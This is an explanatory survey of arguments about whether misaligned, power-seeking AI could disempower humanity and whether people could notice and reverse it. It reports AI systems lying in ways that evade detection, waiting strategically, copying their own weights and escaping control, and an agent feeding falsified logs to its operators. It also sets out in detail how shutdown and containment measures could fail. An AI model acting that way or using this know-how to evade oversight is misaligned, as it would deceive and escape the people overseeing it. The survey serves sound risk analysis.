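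He expects the same to happen with AI. By the time a dangerous system appears, there will already be many other advanced systems, including specialised ones that defend computer networks. States will have separate militaries with separate AI systems, and the United States will have every incentive to ensure its systems can fight China's. For humanity to lose everything, he thinks, these systems would have to fail in very similar ways and work together to deceive people from the start. An AI would also need a large share of the world's computing power, and he sees no reason for people to let it have that.

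Aschenbrenner did not expect all this to prevent serious harm. He accepted Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4, and thought damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible. He gave 20% to premise 5, that high-impact power-seeking would lead to total disempowerment, while Carlsmith gave it 40%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Aschenbrenner mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment.

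The philosopher Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, also wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems. He thought humans might have advantages other than intelligence. Carlsmith mentions, for example, that the world's infrastructure is built mainly for human use. But Levinstein also suggested that people might give AI systems power voluntarily, and his figure for premise 5 was 50%, slightly higher than Carlsmith's.

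China and Amazon are imperfect comparisons for an AI. Both consist of people, who need food, can be arrested, and often disagree with their leaders, and both face rivals with roughly the same mental abilities. They show that competition can restrain a very large power-seeker when its rivals are similar to it, but they are weaker evidence about one that thinks much faster than its rivals or can copy itself.

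Aschenbrenner made an exception for a sudden jump in one system's abilities, which he called "foom", and for long-lasting deception by many systems at once. The first exception has become more important to his own views. By 2024 he was predicting that superintelligence would follow about a year after AI able to do any remote job, and that it would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is right, the balance of power he relied on in 2021 might not last long enough to help. (Whether an AI could use a first success to outgrow its rivals is a separate question.)

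### Losing to many systems at once

Premise 5 doesn't require a single AI to win. In an example from Carlsmith's reply to Aschenbrenner, many very powerful AI systems each try to maximise clicks on a different website. Their power is balanced, so none can defeat the others, but humans can no longer compete with any of them and have no influence on this balance. The world gradually fills up with whatever produces clicks.

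So the balance protects humans only if they remain competitive. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. In the first, people learn to build aligned AI that is as capable as misaligned AI. In the second, they never learn to do this, but they stay competitive through control of computing power, good security, existing militaries, simpler AI tools, and misaligned systems that still do useful work under supervision. He would be happy with the first. He regards the second as a temporary fix, if it works at all, because these advantages would have to keep up with ever more capable systems.

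This is where he differs most from Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and doesn't seem especially hard. Least privilege and monitoring probably work well against systems weaker than their overseers. Neither side has shown that these methods would keep working against much stronger systems, particularly when customers want those systems to have wide access.

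*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes how people could also give AI systems more and more power voluntarily, even if each system does what its developer and user want. If the systems are aligned, this isn't the misaligned power-seeking that premise 5 describes. But it would leave people with fewer resources of their own if some systems later turned out to be misaligned.

### Shared flaws and cooperation

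Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith replies that this objection combines three separate possibilities: many systems might be misaligned, many might deceive people, and they might actively collaborate. He thinks widespread misalignment is quite likely if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, since everyone who builds them would then build misaligned ones. He would then expect a lot of deception, but each system could deceive people for its own reasons, without a common plan.

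AI systems can also collaborate. The evaluator METR found that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined in a break-in in July 2026. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on collaboration, because two misaligned systems can be enemies without either being a useful ally to humans.

American and Chinese military AIs would have directly opposed tasks, so Aschenbrenner thinks it would take an extreme failure for them to work together instead of fighting. Carlsmith doubts that people could tell one misaligned system to fight another and be happy with the result. They would have to control its opportunities and incentives closely, which is much the same problem they had already failed to solve. They would also want it to win, so they would be tempted to give it more autonomy and resources. It might then do as asked until the enemy system was beaten, and keep the resources afterwards.

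Rivalry between AI systems would still help people in some ways. One system might expose another's deception if it gained by doing so, and Carlsmith thinks developers should try to create such incentives. Competition could also delay a system's bid for power by making it riskier. But these benefits would last only as long as humans could offer the systems something or threaten them.

### What safety costs the defenders

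People defending against misaligned AI may be at a disadvantage, because making their own systems safe can require extra training or limits on what the systems may do. AI researchers call this burden the alignment tax. Developers who skip these measures can put the resources into more capable systems. Carlsmith suggests that, over time, the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful AI, while careful ones fall behind or lower their standards.

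Safety measures put careful developers at a more serious disadvantage if they slow growth than if they only use up a fixed share of computing power. Suppose careful developers start with ten times as much computing power as reckless ones. If safety uses up a fifth of it, they still have eight times as much, and they can keep that lead indefinitely if both groups grow at the same rate. But if the careful group's resources double every twelve months and the reckless group's every ten, the tenfold lead disappears in about seventeen years. If the careful group needs twenty-four months to double, the lead disappears in under five years.

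Carlsmith concedes that this may not happen. Drug companies compete fiercely without abandoning safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market pressure have set a high enough minimum standard. The more responsible developers may also be the ones with the most money and talent. But a commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that every very capable AI after the first must also be aligned, or the existing systems must be able to stop it. Whether they can stop it depends on whether attack or defence is easier at the time, which could differ between computer networks and biological weapons.

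### An AI that controls one cloud provider

Suppose that a misaligned AI gains control of a large cloud provider, a company that rents out the computers in its data centres. The provider owns a fifth of the world's computing power for AI. (The case and all its numbers are invented.)

| | What the AI has | What it lacks for global control |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The provider's own logs and alarms | Control over what customers, banks and power companies notice |
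| Computing power | A fifth of the world's total, enough for a great many copies | The other four-fifths, and factories that make new chips |
| Money | The provider's accounts and income | Any assurance that customers will stay and banks will keep paying out |
| Automated infrastructure | The data centres' controls, and access to some customers' systems | Most factories, power stations and weapons |
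| Human labour | Employees who think their instructions are genuine | Workers, police and soldiers who answer to others |
| Technology development | Software for design and simulation | Laboratories and plants to test and build its designs |

The AI's biggest gap seems to be the four-fifths of the world's computing power that it doesn't control. The defenders have four times as much as the AI, but they can use it against the AI only if they can trust the systems that run on it. If the systems on half of it are unreliable, the defenders' usable share falls from 80% to 40% of the world's total, which is twice what the AI has. If the AI then doubles the efficiency of its own software, the two sides have equal effective computing power, even though the AI hasn't taken over any more machines.

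Carlsmith also argues that an existing AI system could be a serious threat even with a small fraction of the world's computing power, because running a system takes far less computing power than training it. He suggests that designing biological weapons, for example, might not take much computing power, though building them would require access to physical infrastructure.

That access, together with the labour to keep it working, is probably the most important thing the AI lacks. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all supplied by people who could stop. A second cloud provider would give the AI more computers but leave it dependent in the same way. Money and secrecy help mainly because they let the AI get people to work for it unknowingly. To disempower humanity permanently, it would need machines that can maintain and replace themselves, or enough people who would keep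 working for it even after others found out.

It could still do enormous damage without either. It might shut down hospitals and banks that depend on its data centres, or threaten to do so unless people keep the power on. The gap may also close without any effort by the AI, if companies and governments automate factories, power grids and weapons and hire the provider to run them. The AI's gains are much more likely to stay local if those systems can run without the provider, and if the replacement AI is not also misaligned.

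## The view that failed attempts would be noticed and corrected

An AI that lacks the means to take over might still try if it overestimates its chances. Some people expect such mistakes to come early and to protect humanity from worse ones later. A visible failure that reveals a danger while people can still correct it is usually called a "warning shot".

On this view, developers build weaker systems before stronger ones. Some of the weaker systems are misaligned and seek power when they have little chance of keeping it, because they are poor at predicting what people will notice. People see this and shut them down, which is fairly easy while the systems are weak. The failures then prompt research, product recalls, laws and perhaps treaties before more dangerous systems arrive.

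Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued for a version of this view in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). He said that if progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it could be catastrophic. He presumed that developers wouldn't go ahead with systems that kept failing in horrible and confusing ways, and he expected them to have time to find solutions. The argument depends heavily on progress being gradual, and how much time there would be to learn is a separate question.

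Carlsmith accepts much of this view. He expects developers to provoke misaligned power-seeking deliberately, in settings they are confident they can control. He also thinks a serious failure would lead to more than the shutdown of one system. Suppose an AI steals money from a bank. The bank turns it off, the developer recalls the model from its other customers, and regulators demand new safeguards from the whole industry. The next systems then enter a world better prepared for them. Carlsmith calls this a corrective feedback loop. He finds it plausible that people would go through a series of worsening failures, some of them very harmful, and contain each one.

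### Why reckless systems might act first

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that the first AI to attempt a takeover will probably be a bad judge of its own chances. (Leeroy Jenkins is a video-game player who charged into battle before his team was ready.) In titotal's simplest model, a thousand AI systems are secretly planning to defeat humanity. Each would need ten years of preparation for an 80% chance of winning, but has to estimate for itself how long it needs. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years.

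Most of the systems are roughly right, but the first attack comes from the one with the lowest estimate. In repeated runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, or about 7.5 years with only ten systems.

The number of systems matters because each system's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of n systems acts too early is 0.5^n, which is 12.5% for three systems and about 0.1% for ten. But a thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same mistake, so they might provide little more protection than a single system.

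A system also has reasons to hurry. If it waits, people may discover its plans or replace it, and a rival AI may act first. One failed attempt could prompt other systems to act before a crackdown. Some systems might wait until they were almost certain of winning, but titotal's argument only requires one to act sooner.

The result is less secure when AI improves quickly compared with the time needed to prepare a takeover. In one simulation, titotal spread new versions over fifty years, while the preparation time they needed fell from a hundred years to one. The early systems were overconfident, but their plans still took decades, so later, more accurate systems attacked first. When the initial preparation time was seventy years instead of a hundred, the first attack was premature again. titotal presents all these models only as illustrations, and their outcomes depend on the numbers chosen.

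Even in the favourable runs, a premature attack could do harm, because a system that acts early still has some chance of success, though less than the 80% it wanted. The model also stops at the first attack, so it doesn't cover what people learn from that attack or what the other 999 systems do next.

### Precedents for restraint

The corrective feedback loop works only if people are willing to give up something useful or profitable after a failure. Carlsmith offers several precedents, which he describes as his impressions rather than historical research. High-profile accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, though he suspects these reductions did more harm than good. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. Societies have avoided human cloning and some kinds of human genetic engineering,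 mainly for ethical reasons. He also believes armies used chemical weapons less in combat in the Second World War than in the First.

Only some of these precedents involve learning from failure. People objected to human cloning without first seeing a disaster, so that case shows that societies can refuse a technology, but it is weak evidence that an accident would make them do so. Countries also gave up little by refusing it, because a country without human clones doesn't fall behind in trade or war. Nuclear power is a closer match, since the accidents came first and the industry was valuable. But countries that built fewer reactors could burn coal and gas instead, while a country that gave up advanced AI might have no comparable substitute.

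Garfinkel himself raised a related difficulty in a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*. Over the long run, he said, competition has often decided how people use a technology. Farming states could take land from hunter-gatherers, and states that chose not to industrialise became easier to colonise. Even if people had somehow agreed not to farm for 5,000 years, someone might have started planting once the agreement broke down. He thought permanent restraint was a lot to expect. But correction may not require permanent restraint, since a temporary halt would be enough if researchers used it to learn how to make the systems safe.

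Nate Soares and Carlsmith argued about the precedents in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares's main example was Covid-19, which he called a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that the world would not even ban gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious. He thought this research had dubious benefits and was supported by only a handful of academics. He expected restraint to be much harder with AI because it has enormous businesses behind it.

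Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and tried to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It killed 50 million people before others stopped it by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He could readily imagine research bans afterward, and countries threatening to bomb anyone who built a large enough computing cluster.

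Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he didn't expect it to happen. The AI would have to be able to do that much damage but not to kill everyone, and he thought systems might pass through that range of capability very quickly. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was considering changing his probability for premise 5, because a trillion dollars of damage might be more strongly correlated with total disempowerment than he had assumed.

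If Soares is right, the failures most likely to change policy are also the least likely to happen. Correction would then depend on people taking smaller failures seriously.

### Why visible failures might become rarer

Developers can try to fix smaller failures, but the fix may not address the cause. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that developers penalise for lying. They want it to learn not to lie, but they can penalise only the lies they detect. The system might learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect, and training might even teach it which lies those are.

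Suppose a system tells 100 lies during testing and its developers catch 90. They then train it until they catch none. The system may have become honest, or it may still tell lies like the ten they missed, and the test results would be the same either way. The developers could keep some lie-detection methods out of training and use them only as a final check, but that would help only with lies those methods can detect. Carlsmith argues from incentives, not experiments, so his point doesn't establish how often training produces concealment.

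In the exchange with Carlsmith, Soares described a more extreme case, in which a laboratory finds its AI drawing up plans to kill all humans and retrains it until the plans no longer appear. Carlsmith thought the heads of leading laboratories would react much more strongly than that to an explicit plan for mass murder, but he was less sure how they would react to something less blatant.

Systems may also misbehave less often because they have become better at judging which attempts people would stop. Such a system could keep behaving well long after its release, until circumstances changed. Carlsmith suggests that it might stop cooperating if other misaligned systems disrupted society so badly that cooperation was no longer worthwhile.

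People who saw fewer failures might then conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the earlier systems had been too stupid to behave well. The second conclusion is particularly dangerous because it suggests that making systems more intelligent would fix the problem.

There might also be few warnings to begin with. To seek power deliberately, a system needs to understand what power would do for it. Carlsmith notes that this may take much the same kind of understanding as knowing what would happen if people caught it. If systems develop both abilities at almost the same time, the period of clumsy, obvious attempts could be very short, even if AI overall improves gradually. titotal's argument partly answers this concern, because a single system with poor judgment would be enough to reveal the danger. Detection methods may also improve.

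### The selection effect in observed failures

Suppose 20 AI systems would seek power if they thought they could succeed. Fifteen misjudge their chances, make an attempt, and are stopped. The other five judge correctly that they would fail, so they wait. The public record now contains 15 attempts, all successfully corrected, but it doesn't include the five systems that are waiting.

That rate doesn't show how people would fare against the other five. The 15 were noticed because they were worse at judging when to act than the five that stayed hidden. Because of this selection effect, the noticed cases are unrepresentative of the ones people most need to know about.

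The record would look the same if only 15 systems had ever been misaligned, so it doesn't prove that any hidden ones exist. But the 15 cases that seem to show that correction works also suggest that the training doesn't reliably produce aligned systems. If all the systems were trained with similar methods, those failures are a good reason to suspect the ones that have behaved well.

A fall in the number of failures is just as ambiguous. The table extends the example to a second generation of systems, again with invented numbers.

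| Systems | Would seek power if they could succeed | Misjudge their chances and fail | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Second generation, if training has improved their aims | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Second generation, if only their judgement has improved | 20 | 5 | 15 |

In both versions of the second generation, observed failures fall from 15 to 5, and people correct every one. The number of waiting systems falls from 5 to 1 in the first version but rises from 5 to 15 in the second.

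To tell the two apart, developers need evidence that doesn't depend on a system making its attempt at a bad moment. They could stage an opportunity that looked safe to exploit, such as an apparently unmonitored account with money in it, and see which systems took it. This would expose waiting systems as long as they couldn't tell the staged opportunity from a real one. The most capable systems are likely to be the hardest to fool, so their passing the test would be less reassuring.

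### Recognising a problem without solving it

Even after a clear warning, people still have to find out what went wrong. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with the Apollo programme. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed all three Apollo 1 crew members. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leak-prone coolant line. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded.

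Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are more like alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison. When a model misbehaves, developers usually can't find the equivalent of the worn wire, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after several widely reported cases in which users suffered psychosis or died by suicide.

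Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the world has already ignored many warnings, a reaction they call a "collective shrug". Around 2010, some people argued that everyone would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and others have cheated on programming tasks or attempted blackmail. But most of these incidents did little or no harm, and some were contrived experiments in which the model may have been playing a role. Indifference to them is only weak evidence of how people would respond to a real theft or attack. Yudkowsky and Soares were also writing before the break-ins by AI agents in July 2026, which drew a stronger official response.

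In *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer an explanation for why people might keep dismissing warnings. Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, and too early, so others rightly dismiss it. By the time the danger is real, they argue, people are used to dismissing that kind of alarm and do so again.

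The essayist Gwern doubts that people will agree on what counts as a warning. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible happened, one person sees a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug that the developer quickly fixed. When Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny because it obviously couldn't carry out the threats. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of earlier faults that staff had come to accept because each one had done no harm, a pattern engineers call the normalisation of deviance.

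Understanding the danger may not be enough either, because those who understand it don't control everyone else. Carlsmith thinks a time might come when nearly all careful developers know that certain systems are prone to seek power, but other people use them anyway. Some of those people would think the risk was lower, and others would accept it for profit, military advantage or a cure for a disease. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which a developer might consider worth taking. If a hundred developers each take that chance independently, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

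Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s. Emissions were still a serious and growing problem when he wrote in 2021. The comparison may be too pessimistic, as he partly acknowledges. Harm from an AI could be immediate and easy to trace, and it could fall on the developer's own staff, while most of the harm from emissions comes later and falls on other people.

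### What a warning needs in order to work

The precedents turned out so differently partly because a warning leads to correction only if people notice the event, attribute it to the right cause, understand it well enough to know what to change, and then make the change.

| Event | Seen | Correctly attributed | Understood | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 fire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a new spacecraft |
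| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes, perhaps too strongly in some countries |
| Covid-19, as a warning about laboratory research | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Gain-of-function research largely continued as of August 2025 |
| Climate change | Yes, gradually | Yes | Yes | Too little |
| Sydney's threats | Yes | Yes | Not fully | Mainly with patches |

Covid-19 is therefore a less clear case of deliberate neglect than Soares suggests. Researchers still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, which gave opponents of new restrictions an easy reply. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even a small chance that risky research had killed millions should have been enough to ban it. That is a reasonable view of what people should have done, but the lack of a ban suggests that a disputed cause is often enough to prevent action, and the cause of an AI disaster could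 also be disputed.

Some AI failures would be easier to interpret. One contributor to the online discussion *what convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* gives the example of a model caught copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers outside its developer's control. If the model had clearly worked around security measures to do this, misalignment might be the only plausible explanation. The contributor concedes that some cases of self-copying would look more innocent, and that a model able to do this might already have caused a catastrophe in another way.

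Suppose each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that a single warning works is 0.8^4, or about 41%. With three independent warnings, the chance that at least one works rises to about 79%. Repeated warnings are an advantage of gradual progress, but they are unlikely to be independent. If a government ignored the first warning because it lacked technical staff or feared falling behind a rival, it may well ignore the next two for the same reason.

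Preparation can make failed attempts more likely to be noticed and corrected. In a *Q&A*, researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology discuss their proposed framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. This could help officials see a warning and act on it, though someone would still have to work out why the system misbehaved.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a minor disaster could lead to a ban on developing superintelligence. They cite the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a precedent. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. A warning about AI might have a similar effect if people in several governments already had a plan and were waiting for a chance to use it.

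## The view that humans could take back what an AI had seized

If people notice an AI's power-seeking too late to prevent it, they may still be able to undo it. The main reason to think so is that the AI depends on chips, electricity, cooling and repair work that people control, and people can manage for a time without most of the machines it runs on. How much this helps depends on what the AI has taken and how much damage people would accept to get it back.

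### What an AI needs from people

People supply nearly all of the chips, data centres, power and cooling that the most capable AI systems need, and they could stop, as in the cloud-provider example. One company dominates the market for the chips, and another dominates their manufacture, in plants that need equipment from still other firms. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the systems also run in large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. A single site can draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026).

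People lived without AI data centres until recently and could do so again, at great expense. They would find it harder to give up everything else an AI uses, such as the power grid, which also supplies hospitals, water pumps and food warehouses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power supply. These are roughly in order of how much people would suffer from a shutdown, from least to most, so people's advantage over the AI shrinks along the list.

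*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI's dependence on people could protect them. Repeated shocks damage the AI population, which recovers only with human help. The more the AI systems harm humans, the less help they get, so the AI population shrinks relative to the human population, which never drops to zero. This protection disappears if AI systems can restore themselves without people. Even when they need human help, the model guarantees only that people survive, and their role might be reduced to repairing the AI systems.

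But an AI might get people to work for it unknowingly, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it could also covertly influence leaders and public opinion. People can therefore use an AI's dependence on human suppliers against it only if those suppliers find out what they are supporting and enough of them stop.

### Money, a data centre and scattered copies

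Money is usually the easiest of these to take back. If the trading AI described earlier moved its fund's money into accounts that only it controlled, the banks would still have the records and a court could freeze the accounts. The money is harder to recover once the AI has used it to buy cryptocurrency, because no bank can cancel a transfer, or to pay firms that acted in good faith. Even then, exchanges and suppliers can make the money useless to the AI by refusing its payments. They would have to recognise the payments first, which is difficult if the AI trades through companies that look legitimate.

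In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that American officials could not cut the electricity to a captured data centre both quickly and lawfully, even though it has a physical address, doors and power cables. They describe six increasingly drastic responses, each with its own weaknesses.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the AI | Its developer, or the firm using it | The AI hides what it is doing |
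| Disconnecting it and cancelling its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has other accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shutting down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Forcing network companies to disconnect it | Several private firms | One missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are untested |
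| Cutting grid power | A utility or the government | Backup power keeps the site running |

In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts an AI agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines, outside the original developer's control. For weeks the agent gives the firm falsified logs while breaking into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. Cutting grid power might not stop it, since backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent incidents. Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to shut the agent down is through the courts.

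Most of these obstacles would delay a recovery but not prevent it. Backup generators run out of fuel, and Colgan and colleagues accept that authorities might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. But their analysis covers only an AI that can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, and an AI that expected a slow court case would have good reason to try to do so.

Copies on an unknown number of machines are much harder to remove. The machines may belong to thousands of owners in dozens of countries, with no single building to enter or account to freeze, and nobody has a list that would show when every copy has been removed. If there are 10,000 copies and a search has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, 100 copies would remain on average. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, the search would need about a 99.999% chance of finding each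 copy.

### Whether AI can survive outside its developer's computers

The evidence on whether an AI could spread like this changed considerably during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems had shown only in certain laboratory settings that they could keep running despite attempts to shut them down. They couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks.

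METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. It expected that within months agents would be able to make them substantially more robust.

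Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study, that by October some models could complete the whole copying process in simplified tests. They estimated that small models might be able to spread across cheap household devices within months. The number of copies might take days to double, but there would be no central point at which to shut them off. Also in October, Sourbut (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, although AI systems had already broken out of their restrictions and hacked other organisations' computers.

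Copying itself is much easier for an AI than sustaining itself. An AI running on household devices would depend on their owners to pay for electricity, and the devices would wear out. To sustain itself fully, an AI would have to keep power stations running and manufacture new chips, and none of these studies tested whether it could. A small model on a household device would also be far less capable than the systems people most fear.

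An AI doesn't have to sustain itself if people keep its machines running for their own reasons. City rats live on human food and in human buildings, and they would fare badly if the people left. Yet cities haven't got rid of them, because nobody can take away the food and buildings from the rats alone. A widely copied AI might be hard to remove for the same reason, if it ran on machines that people also needed.

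### Vermeer's three options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer sets aside local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and examines three options that might have global reach.

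A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would be the most violent option. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space to destroy the electronics the AI runs on, because the pulses would induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations.

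The pulses might damage power lines more than computers. People would then lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, while the AI might recover from backups or continue through shielded robots. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the conditions for using this option are extremely unlikely to be met, especially if the effect has to be global.

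A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network companies could withdraw the announcements that tell data which route to take. The United States would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. The AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
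- The twelve organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could shut them down. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be easier. But stored copies of the directory would keep much of the system working for about a day, and an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- Engineers could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, along with undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would continue over private and satellite links.

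Shutting down the internet would contain the AI without removing it. Copies could keep running on machines they had already reached, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet. The shutdown would also badly disrupt financial systems, public safety, traffic control, military operations and much of industry.

The remaining option is to send specialised AI against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto the rogue AI's machines and use up the computing power it needed, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete the rogue system. Both would have to break into machines and adapt as the rogue AI fought back. A hunter restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to win, and one with as much independence as its target might itself escape control. But people could give a hunter entire data centres,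 which would be a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for computing power.

Specialised AI would do less direct damage than the other two options, but it could leave people with a second uncontrolled system to remove. Vermeer suggests building a kill switch into the vermin, and notes that the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer considers specialised AI the most likely of the three to work, though still highly speculative. Combining the options might help, but Vermeer doubts it would be enough.

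These discouraging conclusions concern the hardest version of the problem. In Vermeer's scenario, the rogue AI can already survive without human maintainers, so people have lost their main advantage before the emergency begins. The United States also acts alone and without preparation. If many countries had agreed on a plan beforehand, each could disconnect machines on its own territory. Vermeer recommends preparing for such coordinated responses. The paper gives little reason to doubt that people could retake a single data centre.

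### When people could act but won't

People may fail to reverse an AI's seizure of power because they are unable to, or because they are unwilling to accept the consequences. Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction between incidents in which regaining control is impossible and those in which it is extremely costly. The two problems call for different remedies, since better off switches don't help much if nobody is willing to use them.

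*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation could end up in the second position. The organisation hands an important function, such as running a hospital network or processing payments, to an AI. It still has the legal right to switch the AI off and physical access to the machines, but the staff who knew how to do the work have left, and no other system can replace the AI. The paper suggests keeping independent fallback systems and human expertise, and testing the changeover before an emergency.

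The choice can be put in a simple formula. Let H be the harm the AI could do, r the probability that it will do that harm if people leave it running, q the chance that a shutdown would prevent it, and K the cost of the shutdown. On average, the shutdown is worth its cost if

r × q × H > K.

The table uses invented figures, with H at $10 trillion throughout.

| Situation | r | q | Expected harm prevented | K | Worth it? |
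|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with the AI in one data centre | 10% | 90% | $0.9 trillion | $0.01 trillion | Yes |
| Later, with copies across a country's networks | 50% | 60% | $3 trillion | $5 trillion | No |
| The same, but with good fallback systems | 50% | 60% | $3 trillion | $2 trillion | Yes |
| The same, but officials doubt the evidence | 10% | 60% | $0.6 trillion | $2 trillion | No |

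In the early case, a one-in-ten suspicion more than justifies a shutdown. By the time the evidence is stronger, a shutdown costs 500 times as much and is less likely to succeed. Fallback systems reverse the decision without weakening the AI.

If the alternative is permanent human disempowerment, H is far larger than $10 trillion, and even a shutdown that did terrible harm could be justified. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures include shutting down power and production, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Officials would have to give an order that would almost certainly kill people, to prevent a takeover that was still only predicted. Gruetzemacher reserves such measures for imminent disempowerment and says they require very high confidence, but admits that this confidence may not come quickly.

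Preparations that make a shutdown more survivable, such as emergency food supplies, could therefore make officials more willing to order one. They could also deter an AI from attempting a takeover by lowering its estimate of its chance of success, the p in the earlier condition for a takeover bid. An AI would estimate a higher p if it expected people to back down when hospitals lost power than if it knew the hospitals could cope.

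### Automation and delay

People's advantage shrinks as robots take over running power stations, repairing data centres and making chips. An AI would need the whole supply chain, including mines and the factories that make chip-making equipment, to survive indefinitely without people. But a year or two of automated repair and spare parts might be enough for it to outlast an attempt to remove it.

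Physical dependence would also decline if capable AI came to need fewer resources, as Lohn points out. (An AI that no longer depended on people would also have less reason to settle for sharing power, as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues.)

Engineers could try to deliberately preserve some of this dependence. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots' hardware should require regular authorisation from systems under human control, and that power plants should keep physical shutdown switches that no cyberattack can bypass. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Existing versions would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and countries with access to the chips would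 have to coordinate. Such measures would also do little about an AI running on older or ordinary devices without these controls.

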